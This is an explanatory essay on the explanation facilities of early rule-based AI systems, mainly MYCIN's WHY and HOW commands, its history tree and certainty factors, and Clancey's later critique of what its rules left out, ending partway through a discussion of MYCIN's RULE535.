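# Explanation facilities in early AI systems and what they could reveal about the system's reasoning

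## Rule-based programs and the questions their users asked

An explanation facility is the part of a program that answers users' questions about the program's conclusions, the questions it asks, or the knowledge it holds. Researchers began building these facilities in the early 1970s for programs that reasoned with hand-written if-then rules. The best documented one belonged to MYCIN, which physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University developed through the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections and the drugs that treat them. Its builders called MYCIN an expert system, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* defines as a program that solves complex problems about as well as an expert, that people can understand, and that takes in new knowledge without much trouble.

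In a MYCIN consultation, the program printed questions at a terminal and the physician typed short answers. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces parts of a session about a 55-year-old man whose blood culture had grown an unidentified organism. The program asked about the organism's stain and shape, its likely point of entry into the body, burns and fever, among other things. After fifty or more questions, MYCIN printed four candidate organisms and recommended one drug, gentamicin, to cover all four, with a dose based on the patient's weight. A physician about to act on that advice would have obvious questions to ask in return, both during the consultation and at the end.

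### Rules, goals and backward chaining

A rule links a premise, made up of one or more conditions, to a conclusion. Under MYCIN's RULE009, if an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain) and a coccus (round), then it is probably *Neisseria*, a genus that includes one cause of meningitis. The rule has a certainty factor of .8. Certainty factors are MYCIN's measure, from -1 to 1, of how strongly evidence supports or opposes a conclusion.

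In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues also print RULE009 as the computer stored it, in the programming language LISP. Its first condition is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`, where CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is considering. The builders made all the rules from a library of 60 elements like SAME, which was small enough that the program could translate any rule into English.

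The stored rules, along with tables of facts such as which parts of the body are normally sterile, make up the knowledge base. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* counts 200 rules in 1975, and the number had reached almost 500 by 1978. A separate piece of code, the rule interpreter, decides which rules to try and in what order, and applies them. The medical knowledge is in the rules, so a physician could add or correct one without changing the interpreter.

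MYCIN's developers chose rules largely because of how the physicians talked. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the group first tried to store medical knowledge as a network of linked concepts, but found the subject too untidy. Asking the specialists to tell everything they knew also failed. They succeeded by going through one difficult patient at a time and pressing for the reason behind each decision. Each reason became a rule, which the specialists could read back and criticise. The individual rules were therefore readable before anyone had built much of an explanation facility, which made the facility much easier to build.

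MYCIN worked mainly by backward chaining. Its interpreter started from a goal, which is a question to be settled, such as the identity of an organism, and looked for rules that could settle it. The steps for RULE009 were as follows.

1. The goal is the identity of the organism. The interpreter looks up the rules whose conclusions concern identity, and RULE009 is among them.
2. The first condition of RULE009 concerns the Gram stain. If the program has no value for the stain yet, finding one becomes a goal in its own right, a subgoal.
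3. The Gram stain is a laboratory result, so the program asks the physician for it.
4. If the answer is "negative", the interpreter moves on to the organism's shape. If the shape is coccus, the program records *Neisseria* with strength .8. If it is a rod, the rule fails. If the physician does not know, the interpreter passes over the rule.

The opposite method, forward chaining, starts from the known facts and draws whatever follows from them. The Stanford group decided against it as the main method because a physician would have had to enter the relevant findings at the start, perhaps in a special input language. With backward chaining, the program could ask for what it needed and work from one-word answers.

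*Rule-Based Expert Systems* summarizes backward chaining as a function of a few lines. The function looks for the goal among the known facts. If the goal isn't there, it finds a rule that concludes it and tests each of that rule's conditions in the same way. Otherwise, it asks the user. MYCIN, however, asked the physician first for most laboratory data and used rules only if it got no answer. Because most rules gave uncertain conclusions, it also tried every rule relevant to the goal instead of stopping at the first that succeeded, unless it could reach an answer with certainty.

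Shortliffe traces, from the top, one of the long chains of goals that could lead to a question. Every consultation began with a single rule whose first condition was that some organism requires therapy. To check this condition, the interpreter used a rule that organisms causing significant disease require therapy. To determine whether an organism was significant, it used further rules, including one that an organism from a normally sterile site is probably significant. No rule could infer the site of the culture, so the program asked the physician where the specimen came from. The physician saw only this question, and the reason for it lay several goals further up the chain.

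In MYCIN's early form, every question came from a rule that the interpreter was trying at that moment, so printing the rule was a reasonable first answer to a user puzzled by a question. The link between questions and rules weakened somewhat as the program grew. Physicians complained that the questions came in an unfamiliar order, and the developers added a fixed set of opening questions for each new culture or organism, which the program asked whether or not a rule needed the answers.

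### Where explanation facilities came from

At least one program answered "why?" before MYCIN. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, describes a system, usually known as SHRDLU, that took typed English commands and moved simulated toy blocks about on a table. In his sample dialogue, the program has removed a small pyramid from a red cube while building a stack, and the user asks why. SHRDLU replies that it did so to get rid of the pyramid. As the user keeps asking, it gives successively higher-level reasons: to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to build the stack, and finally "because you asked me to". SHRDLU could answer these questions because it kept selected parts of the tree of subgoals it had worked through. The user could also ask how it had built the stack, and got a list of the main steps in order.

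Winograd acknowledged that SHRDLU could report on a stack it had built but could not examine its own procedures and describe in English how it builds stacks in general. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it replied "I don't know" because the scene contained no example and the program had no easy way to consult the instructions governing its movements.

It is unclear how much SHRDLU influenced the MYCIN group. Scott and colleagues credit Winograd with a method for finding the roots of words, which is a much smaller influence. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the builders' history, names two other influences, SCHOLAR, which could hold a dialogue about the geography of South America, and a 1973 paper by Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gorry's group had written a program to advise on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, a formal method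 for choosing among a small set of actions. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought the method too narrow to support a clinical adviser by itself. He listed explanation among the chief problems left to solve. He argued that if experts were to use and improve such a program directly, it had to give reasons in terms a physician could understand and identify the steps and facts behind a deduction, so that the expert could correct them. Users also needed an easy way to find out what the program knew about a subject.

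MYCIN's explanation facility was much cruder at that point. Shortliffe had added a debugging command, RULE, which a user could type in reply to a question to see the rule under consideration, printed in LISP. At the weekly research meetings, the group agreed that an English version would also be useful to physicians, and wrote the translation routines. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, the facility could explain a question only by showing that one rule.

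Over the next two years explanation became a major part of the project. Randall Davis, a graduate student, turned RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat to trace the reasoning from the current rule up towards the program's top goal. He also added HOW, which traced back down to the grounds for a particular statement. Shortliffe wrote a scheme for answering English questions typed at the end of a session, and Carli Scott and William Clancey extended it. By late 1976 the builders considered the features highly polished, and the four described them in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977).

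Not every expert system of the period could explain its reasoning. *History*, a chapter on the development of expert-system explanations, points out that the medical diagnosis program INTERNIST and the mathematics program MACSYMA had nothing close to an explanation facility. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, had a function named EXPLAIN, but it only printed some internal variables at the end of a run.

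*History* goes further and argues that MYCIN itself had no explanation facility. It attributes the explanations to TEIRESIAS, Davis's separate program, and describes them as a tool for the engineers who maintained the rules, which nobody expected physicians to want. This is partly right, since RULE began as a debugging aid, Davis wrote WHY and HOW as part of his work on TEIRESIAS, and the builders admit that explanation was not a primary focus of the original conception. Engineers benefited first, but the claim about physicians does not fit the early documents, which show that the group had physicians in mind very soon afterwards. The group's first grant application, from October 1973, already promised a component that would explain MYCIN's knowledge and justify specific treatment recommendations, and the article of that year showed the RULE command in use.

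### What the explanations were for

Looking back, the MYCIN builders gave five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Understanding is part of the other four, and the builders tie acceptance closely to persuasion, so three practical purposes remain if those two are counted as one.

The group stressed acceptance by users most. Physicians had rejected programs that presented their conclusions dogmatically, so the group drew up seven conditions for a consultation program. One was that the program explain enough of its reasoning for the physician to decide whether to follow its advice. This also mattered legally and morally, because only the physician could be held responsible for the treatment. The conditions were based largely on the group's intuitions and on watching earlier programs fail. Formal studies of physicians'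 attitudes came later.

Explanations were also meant to help find errors in the rules. The knowledge base grew by small additions, and a new rule could combine with old ones in ways its author had not foreseen. Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the Stanford physicians who worked with the programmers on the early rules, particularly liked seeing what their own rules did in a chain. If the program reached a bad conclusion, they could look for the error in the list of rules behind it.

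The builders also hoped that people would learn from the explanations. They thought that a physician who learned something from a consultation was more likely to come back for another, and that a readable knowledge base might be useful to students.

These purposes conflict more than the builders' list suggests, yet the same printout had to serve all of them. Someone looking for a faulty rule needs an exact account of what the program did, including its mistakes. A doubtful physician might find a smoother, less complete account more persuasive. A student needs to know why a rule holds, which an experienced specialist often already knows.

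### Six questions

Most of what a user could want to ask such a program falls under six questions. The examples below are about a MYCIN consultation.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What did you conclude? | Is the organism a streptococcus? |
| How did you conclude it? | How do you know the culture came from a sterile source? |
| Why do you ask this? | Why does it matter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital? |
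| Why not another conclusion? | Why did you rule out streptococcus? |
| Why is that rule right? | Why should a negative stain and a round shape point to *Neisseria*? |
| Why in this order? | Why look into the site of the culture before the method of collection? |

Scott and colleagues set out to cover all relevant aspects of the system's knowledge and actions, and they list nine basic types of explanation that a facility should give. These include how the program made a decision, how it used a piece of information, why it needed that information or did without it, why it failed to reach some other decision, and what it is currently doing. All nine concern what the program did, is doing or will do with its rules, and none covers why a rule is medically correct or why the program considers things in a particular order. These omissions are understandable because in 1977 the rules came from specialists,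 the users were physicians, and the builders could assume that a physician who read a rule in English would understand the reason for it.

With programs that learn from examples, even the earlier questions in the table become hard to answer. A black-box classifier is a model that learns from data to assign inputs to categories, by a process that people cannot read in their own terms. Nobody wrote its decision logic, so it contains no equivalent of RULE009 for an explanation facility to look up and print.

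## Answering from a record of the rules used

MYCIN answered questions about its reasoning by keeping a record of what the rule interpreter did and printing parts of that record in English. Davis, who wrote the WHY and HOW commands, describes the method in *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on his program TEIRESIAS. He assumed that a replay of a program's actions can serve as an explanation if it is at the right level of detail. If a chess program reports only that it "picked the best choice", the player learns nothing about how it chose. A list of the processor's operations would be just as useless, because nobody could relate them to the chess game. For MYCIN, Davis made the application of a single rule the smallest event reported, since physicians could read the rules.

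The method therefore suits programs whose individual steps mean something to the user. Davis doubted that a replay would help with programs that work mainly by arithmetic. A physician who interrupted a diagnostic program while it was computing probabilities would see a calculation unlike anything physicians do when diagnosing. Davis also concluded that programmers could not yet add explanations to a finished program and had to plan for them early in the design.

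### The history tree

The interpreter kept a rule trace, a record of the goals it pursued, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded. Scott and colleagues call MYCIN's version the history tree. Each node represents a goal and lists the rules the program tried, with the reason for each failure. If the program asked the physician for the answer, the node also holds the question's number. Each subgoal has its own node below the one containing the rule that raised it.

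Part of the tree for an organism labelled ORGANISM-1 looks like this:

- Goal: identity of the organism. Question 7. RULE009 failed; RULE003 succeeded.
  - Goal: Gram stain. Question 11. No rules.
  - Goal: category of the organism. RULE037 succeeded.
    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Question 15. No rules.

The published diagram shows RULE009 failing at its first condition, which requires a negative Gram stain. This is probably a mistake, because the organism in the accompanying dialogue is a gram-negative rod. RULE009 should have failed at its other condition, which requires a round shape.

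### Turning rules into English

To print rules in English, the builders gave every function, attribute and list in the rule language a fragment of text, with gaps where needed. Shortliffe works through the condition `(GRID (VAL CNTXT PORTAL) PATH-FLORA)`. The fragment for GRID is "the (2) associated with (1) is known", with numbers marking the places for its two arguments. PATH-FLORA has the fragment "list of likely pathogens", and PORTAL has "the portal of entry of *", with an asterisk marking the place for the organism. Filling the gaps produces a stilted but readable sentence, which means that the likely pathogens are known for the place where the organism entered the body.

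The wording also depended on the rule's strength. A certainty factor of .8 or more became "strongly suggestive evidence", one from .4 up to .8 became "suggestive evidence", and anything lower became "weakly suggestive evidence". Because the program generated the English from the stored rule, nobody had to rewrite a separate description when a rule changed. One rule that changed was RULE037, which has a condition about hospitals in Scott and colleagues' dialogue but not in Shortliffe's 1975 version.

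The facility could search the rules by content as well as print them, because another set of templates described what each position in a function was for. The function CONCLUDE, for example, had positions for the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the premise, and the strength of the rule. To find every rule that could identify an organism as *Neisseria*, the program took the rules that conclude about identity and kept those with NEISSERIA in the value position.

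### WHY and HOW

Within the facility, the reasoning status checker handled questions during a consultation. When MYCIN asked for a fact, the physician could type WHY instead of an answer. The program then responded in four steps.

1. It printed the question back in full, as a question about why the fact was important. "Why" has other readings, such as why the program was asking now, and it could not answer those.
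2. It found the rule that needed the fact, and the goal that this rule concludes about.
3. It printed the goal and then the rule, with the conditions it had already established listed separately from those still open. If the rule had several conclusions, the one that concerned the goal came first.
4. It numbered the items so that the user could refer to them.

If the user typed WHY again, the program started from the goal it had just printed and repeated the procedure one level up. If the user typed HOW, the program worked in the opposite direction, from a goal or condition down to whatever had determined it.

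Scott and colleagues demonstrate both commands with MYCIN's fifteenth question to a physician, which is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints RULE037. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under the rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also gives slight support (.1) to *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a conclusion that MYCIN prints last.

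The physician types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. MYCIN prints RULE003, which uses the category to identify the organism. One of the rule's conditions already holds, since the blood culture came from a sterile source. The other requires the organism to match at least one member of its category in "air conformation", as the printout has it. This term apparently combines two attributes, the organism's need for oxygen and the way its cells grow in clumps, chains or pairs. If both conditions hold, each matching member of the category gets support of .9.

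The physician then types HOW 1.3 to ask about the third item under the first answer, that the organism is facultative. MYCIN reports that RULE027 supported this with a strength of .8 and gave .2 to the alternative, that the organism grows only without oxygen. For HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

To answer a HOW question about a settled fact, the program searched the trace for all the rules it had applied to that attribute and kept those that bore on the value. A special case arose when the user had supplied the fact without realising it. For example, a user who had entered "blood" as the site of a culture might later see a rule stating that the site was normally sterile, and ask how the program had established this. The reply in *Explanation* is again "You said so", followed by a list of the normally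 sterile sites.

HOW also worked on goals that MYCIN had not yet settled, which required the program to look ahead. In another of Davis's examples, the user asks how MYCIN will establish that an organism's category is known, but not with certainty. The program lists a rule that has already given the Enterobacteriaceae a certainty factor of .8, the rule it is using at that moment, and two rules that may help later. It finds the later rules by taking those it has not yet tried and dropping any with a condition that the physician's answers have already made false. It also defines "known, but not with certainty" as a certainty factor of at least .2 and less than 1. Davis added these numerical definitions because the stock English phrases had often proved unclear.

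Users had to type WHY many times to follow a long chain of goals, and some of the steps were uninformative. RULE140, for instance, concludes that a gram-positive rod belongs to the category of gram-positive rods. Davis let users skip such steps by typing a number after WHY. The program measured the size of each step as minus the logarithm of the rule's certainty factor, so a definitional rule with a factor of 1 had a size of zero. It then scaled the sizes so that the total distance to the top goal was 10. In one session, WHY 4 covered three rules at once. The answer was that MYCIN was trying to determine whether an organism was present in significant numbers in order to decide which organisms the treatment should cover. If this was too compressed, the user could type EXPLAIN to see the steps in between.

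Davis regarded this measure as a rough way to set the level of detail. It did not account for what the user already knew, and it had no formal basis because certainty factors are not probabilities.

The goal tree did not cover everything that MYCIN did. No rule prompted the fixed opening questions, so Davis wrote separate code to answer WHY for them. When a user asked why the site of a culture mattered, the program replied that the site was one of two standard attributes of a culture. It also described the site as "very important" for identifying an organism and "significant" for deciding whether it was a contaminant, a stray organism that had got into the sample. It chose these descriptions by counting the rules that used the site for each purpose, which is a crude measure of medical importance. Much of the final choice of drugs was in ordinary LISP code, which WHY and HOW could not explain.

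### Questions typed in English

For other questions, the user used the general question answerer, after the consultation or during it by typing QA. Its language processing was crude and relied on the narrow vocabulary of infectious disease. Scott and colleagues trace how it handled the question "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?"

1. The program replaced each word with a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words. "Decide" became "conclude".
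2. It compared the result with about 50 patterns to find the type of question. This one was a request for rules, and the program treated the words after "conclude" as a description of the rules' conclusion.
3. It worked out which attributes the words referred to. Several words pointed weakly to attributes that had nothing to do with the question. "Contaminant" pointed strongly to the attribute of that name, so the program kept that one and dropped the rest.
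4. It filled in a form, which in this case called for rules with any conditions and a conclusion about whether an organism is a contaminant.
5. It passed the form to the routine for that type of question, which found ten rules and offered to print them.

The builders called these routines specialists and wrote one for each type of question. They built the necessary facts about the rule interpreter into each specialist, rather than giving the facility a description of the interpreter that it could read. These facts included when the interpreter tries a rule and what makes a rule fail. The specialists could also use indexes that MYCIN already stored with each attribute, which listed the rules that conclude about it and the rules that use it in their conditions.

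General questions were the easiest to answer. The program only had to look in a table to answer whether blood is a sterile site. Some answers about rules included a summary drawn from descriptions the program had generated from groups of similar rules. A user who asked how MYCIN identifies *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* learned that the relevant rules generally use the site of the culture, the Gram stain or the shape of the organism, and that stain and shape tend to appear together.

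To ask about the current patient, the user had to name the organism or culture, as in "ORGANISM-1", so that the program could distinguish the question from a general one. Questions about the current patient fell into five types.

| Type of question | How the specialist found the answer |
|---|---|
| What is this organism's identity? | It looked up the candidates and their certainty factors. |
| How do you know that? | It found the rules, the user's answers, or both, that had supplied the value. |
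| How did you use this fact? | It found the rules that used the fact, the rules that failed because of it, and the rules that failed for some other reason before the fact mattered. |
| Why didn't you find out about this? | It found the rules that would have needed the information and checked why none of them had called for it. |
| What did this rule tell you? | It checked whether the rule had succeeded, failed, or never been relevant. |

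The specialist then filled in a ready-made sentence with the rule, the value and the certainty factor. It could also correct a false assumption in a question. If a user asked why MYCIN had not concluded that an organism was *E. coli* when it had, the program explained how it had reached that conclusion. It could combine facts only in ways that its programmers had provided for. To find out whether two organisms had the same identity, the user had to ask about each one and compare the answers.

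### How a certainty factor was built up

When the user asks how MYCIN knows that ORGANISM-1 is *E. coli*, the program first cites the physician's reply to question 9, which named *E. coli* with a certainty of only .3. It then lists three rules it applied, with the total certainty after each: .47 after RULE021, .55 after RULE084 and .74 after RULE003.

A rule added evidence equal to its strength multiplied by the certainty of its premise. The premise was as certain as its least certain condition, and a condition counted as true only if its certainty was above .2. Shortliffe describes a rule of strength .8 with three conditions whose certainties are 1, .8 and .6. The premise has a certainty of .6, so the rule adds evidence of .8 × .6 = .48.

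To combine a positive total *x* with new positive evidence *y*, MYCIN computed *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so the new evidence closed a fraction *y* of the gap between the current total and 1. The order of the rules did not affect the final result. A reader can also use the formula to work backwards from the printed totals to the evidence that each rule added.

| Source | Evidence added | Calculation | Total |
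|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's answer | .3 | | .3 |
| RULE021 | about .24 | .3 + .24 × .7 | .47 |
| RULE084 | about .15 | .47 + .15 × .53 | .55 |
| RULE003 | about .42 | .55 + .42 × .45 | .74 |

The printout is easy to misread because it gives only the totals. RULE003 provided much stronger evidence than RULE021, but the two rules look about equally important because they raise the total by similar amounts, .19 and .17. RULE003 did not raise it more because the total was already closer to its maximum when the system applied that rule.

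The answer shows how the program built up the .74. If RULE003 had the same strength of .9 as in the hospital dialogue, the certainty of its premise must have been about .47. The user could have printed the rule to see the .9, but the facility had no information about why a rule's author had chosen a particular strength.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by MYCIN's builders, acknowledges that the strengths of the system's rules mixed several kinds of judgement. Some came from published statistics, as in a rule that relates the cause of meningitis to the patient's age. Most combined an estimated probability with a judgement about the harms and benefits of acting on it. The rule for burn patients, for example, gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. A low number could also mean that the rule's author was unsure of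 it. A user who saw a strength of .2 could not tell which of these it reflected.

Until about 1977, MYCIN totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total for a conclusion to .999, and a single opposing rule of strength .8 would then reduce the result to .199, just below the threshold at which the program treated the conclusion as true. Van Melle replaced the subtraction with (*x* + *y*) / (1 − min(|*x*|, |*y*|)), which gives about .99 in the same case.

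A version of the hospital dialogue in *Explanation* seems to use the older method. In it, one rule gives .8 in favor of the organism being facultative, another gives .2 against, and MYCIN reports a total of .6. The later formula would give .75 for the same two rules. Because MYCIN printed the total without the formula, the explanations of the two calculations would look almost identical.

The totals are not probabilities either. Scott and colleagues print all eight of MYCIN's candidates for ORGANISM-1, from *E. coli* at .74 and *Bacteroides* at .7 down to *Salmonella* at .02. The numbers add up to 2.51, although an organism has only one identity. This conflicts with Shortliffe's statement that the positive certainty factors for mutually exclusive values cannot add up to more than 1. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* later found that the original definition of certainty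 factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. A physician could therefore follow every step of the calculation and still be unsure what .74 meant.

### Failed rules, unused facts and circles

The history tree was especially useful for questions about what MYCIN had not concluded or done, since the final advice did not show this. To explain why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program found every rule that could have led it to conclude that the organism was streptococcus, then looked up what had stopped each one. In Scott and colleagues' example, the only such rule is RULE033, which requires a round organism. MYCIN had already established that the organism was not round, so it never tried the rule. When the user asks why the organism cannot be round, MYCIN replies that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

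This answer would help a physician who still suspected streptococcus, because it identifies the laboratory finding to check again. The method works less well if many rules could have led to the rejected conclusion. The user then gets a list of failed rules, can ask about each in turn, and has to judge which failures mattered.

The program could also trace the effects of a single fact. When asked how it used the organism's need for oxygen, it listed three rules that used the fact, five that failed because of it, and nine more that would have used it but did not succeed. A physician who doubted the laboratory's result could use this list to see which parts of the reasoning depended on it.

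A user might need to ask several questions to learn why MYCIN had ignored a fact. In one session the user asks whether MYCIN found out about the patient's blood count. It had not, because only RULE109 would have needed the count, and that rule helps to decide whether an organism is a contaminant. The user asks why MYCIN did not need to decide that, and MYCIN lists six rules that would have required the decision, none of which succeeded. One of them, RULE159, applies only if a particular species of *Corynebacterium* is among the suspected organisms. The user then asks whether the organism is that species, and MYCIN prints its list of candidates, which does not include it. Each answer is accurate but partial, and the user has to combine them into an explanation.

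MYCIN skipped some rules because they would have made it reason in a circle. When a user asks why it did not apply RULE112, the program offers to show the chain. To find the organism's identity, it tried RULE021, which needed information about an earlier organism that might have the same identity. RULE005 could provide that information but needed the organism's oxygen requirements. RULE031 could infer those from the organism's category, but RULE112 could supply the category only if the identity was already established. No single rule in the chain is circular, so a physician reading the rules one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

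Failed rules were also useful for finding gaps in the knowledge base. For a demonstration in *Explanation*, Davis removed a rule and ran a consultation about a 34-year-old man with a blood infection. MYCIN named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as possible causes, and the expert reviewing the case objected to *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS printed the rule responsible, which gives weak support (.3) to *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod and its category is unknown.

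The expert asked how MYCIN had established that the category was unknown. TEIRESIAS replied that no rule had succeeded in finding it and listed two that had failed. It included failed rules in its HOW answers only when an expert was looking for an error, because Davis thought ordinary users would seldom need them. One of the two failed rules, RULE050, would have placed the organism among the Enterobacteriaceae, but it applied only to infections caught in hospital, and this patient had caught his elsewhere. The expert decided that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category and began to type in a new rule. The missing rule was probably for the case that RULE037 covers in the hospital dialogue, where a patient catches the same kind of organism outside hospital. TEIRESIAS could show which rules had failed and why, but the expert had to know enough about bacteria to say what the new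 rule should conclude.

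## What the rules left out: why a rule is right and why it is tried when it is

The expert in Davis's demonstration could supply the missing rule because he already knew the medicine. MYCIN's explanations were much less useful to people who didn't, as Clancey found when he built GUIDON, a program that taught medical students by discussing cases MYCIN had solved. GUIDON, which was running by early 1979, combined MYCIN's medical rules with about 200 tutoring rules and reused MYCIN's explanation facility. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) admits that it was "completely surprising" how little the facility could do for a student, since the job had looked like routine engineering.

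Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes one exchange as pivotal. GUIDON asked a student which organisms might be causing a 34-year-old patient's infection. The student answered *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for that conclusion. But MYCIN had a rule linking ages between 15 and 55 to *Neisseria*, so the student's answer agreed with the knowledge base. MYCIN had not applied the rule because it had not yet settled the other conditions. GUIDON could not tell which conditions were evidence for the organism and which only controlled when the interpreter used the rule.

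Around 1980, Clancey went through MYCIN's roughly 400 rules to see how he might reorganise them for teaching. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) sorts what the rules left out into three kinds of knowledge. The first example is RULE543, under which a patient with bacterial meningitis who is taking steroids may be infected with *E. coli* or one of two similar bacteria.

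- Support is the reason why a rule holds. Steroids weaken the body's defences against bacteria that it normally carries.
- Structure is the classification of the concepts in the rules. Steroids belong with other things that weaken the immune system, and the three organisms all belong to a group called the gram-negative rods.
- Strategy is the plan for using the rules, which determines the goals and hypotheses that the program takes up first. Asking about steroids before alcoholism, if someone had chosen that order deliberately, would be a matter of strategy.

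WHY and HOW could not report any of this, since they worked only with rules and goals. Davis had pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked both justifications for its rules and knowledge about planning. Clancey tried to specify what that knowledge would contain.

### Why a rule holds

Clancey found four kinds of rule in MYCIN, which differ in what justifies them.

| Kind of rule | Example | What justifies it |
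|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* (.6). | The known properties of a class |
| Causal | A patient on steroids may have meningitis caused by *E. coli* (.4). | A process that leads from one to the other |
| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant. | Common knowledge |
| Domain fact | If a patient took a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs it poorly, the dose was not adequate. | A medical definition |

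A program could give a reasonable explanation of any rule except a causal one just by naming the kind of rule it is. The rule that men are not pregnant, for example, does not need a long explanation. A causal rule needs more because it rests on a disease process, which often nobody could have written down in full. Most of MYCIN's causal rules describe medical complications, in which physicians know that one problem leads to another but do not understand the conditions under which it happens.

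Clancey's main example of a causal rule is that MYCIN should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight.

1. A child's bones and teeth are still growing, and the drug binds to them by a chemical process called chelation.
2. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change in the body.
4. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

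The first two steps are biology, and the third is a social judgement because it depends on people not wanting black teeth. MYCIN stored only the age and the prohibition. A user who asked about the rule would have seen it printed in English, with no indication of whether the drug could stain a child's teeth or kill the child.

If a four-year-old has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only drug available, a physician who knows the reason for the rule can break it and accept the stained teeth, but someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether breaking it is safe. The four steps explain why there should be an age limit somewhere in childhood, but they don't determine the exact age, which Clancey's 1986 account gives as seven instead of eight.

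Clancey's other example of why support matters is an outbreak of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients had not been there. Unusual winds had carried the organisms to them. The cases did not fit the usual rule about travel, but the disease was spreading in an ordinary way, and a physician who understood how people catch it could make sense of them.

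Anyone adding these reasons to a program would also have to decide where to stop, because each step in the tetracycline chain depends on further steps. A student might ask which molecules take part in chelation and under what conditions, and the answers would soon require the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey describes the support for a causal rule as a tree in which a finer-grained argument can always justify each step. MYCIN's rules had no such levels, so it could not expand on the steps it stated.

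Clancey would stop the explanation when it reaches something the listener already understands. Most rules against giving an antibiotic follow the same pattern, in which the drug causes an unwanted change such as nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. Once a student sees that discoloured teeth belong on this list, the rule makes sense, and few will ask why discoloured teeth are unwanted. This is convincing, but the stopping point then depends on who is listening and what they want to know. Clancey recognises that both matter but gives no way to measure either. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that addressed part of this problem by using the complexity and importance of each piece of reasoning to tailor explanations to the user.

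An explanation can also satisfy a listener and be wrong. Medical students were long taught that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biological research has since discredited this explanation, but Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid. He also wants a justification to help in deciding when to make an exception to a rule, and this one would be a poor basis for that.

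### How the concepts fit together

Clancey calls another of his examples the leukopenia rule, after the medical term for a shortage of white blood cells. If a complete blood count is available and the white cell count is below 2.5 units, the rule supports three organisms: *E. coli* (.75), *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.5) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.5). To see why, a student needs several links that are missing from the rule:

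1. A white cell count below 2.5 means that the patient has leukopenia.
2. Leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression.
3. A patient with immunosuppression is a compromised host, someone with weakened defences.
4. In a compromised host, bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.
5. Those bacteria include the gram-negative rods and the Enterobacteriaceae.
6. *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella* are among them.

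The chain goes up from a laboratory number to a very general idea about infection, then back down to three particular organisms. Clancey argues that students need this general account before the molecular details, although people often expect an explanation to go into finer detail. Students want to know what part a low white cell count plays in an infection, and the idea that the body's defences are down explains this.

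MYCIN had almost none of these links. It had no term for leukopenia, and nothing in its knowledge base stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. This did not hurt its performance, because the rule went straight from the white cell count to the organisms. Part of the difficulty was the rule language. An author could write a rule that the white cell count is unavailable if nobody took a blood count, but could not record that the white cell count is a component of the blood count. Clancey compares the rules to a network with unlabeled links.

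Generalising also helps with rules that look complicated. RULE500 relates the amount of protein in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord to four types of meningitis, with separate certainty factors for each of five ranges. For example, a value below 41 is evidence of .7 for a viral infection and .5 against a bacterial one, while a value of 300 or more is evidence of .4 for a bacterial infection and .6 against a viral one. MYCIN could print all of this. The expert explained it much more simply, saying that a low value made him think of a virus and a value above 100 made him think of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. When pressed, he added that low protein suggests a short-term illness and high protein a severe or long-lasting one, because infection stimulates the production of protein. A physician would need that explanation before changing any of the numbers.

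### What each condition is for

In the rules discussed so far, nearly all the trouble comes from what is missing between the premise and the conclusion. There are also differences among the conditions within a premise, which MYCIN did not record. RULE535, the alcoholic rule, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
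4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3), a bacterium also called the pneumococcus, and for *E. coli* (.2).

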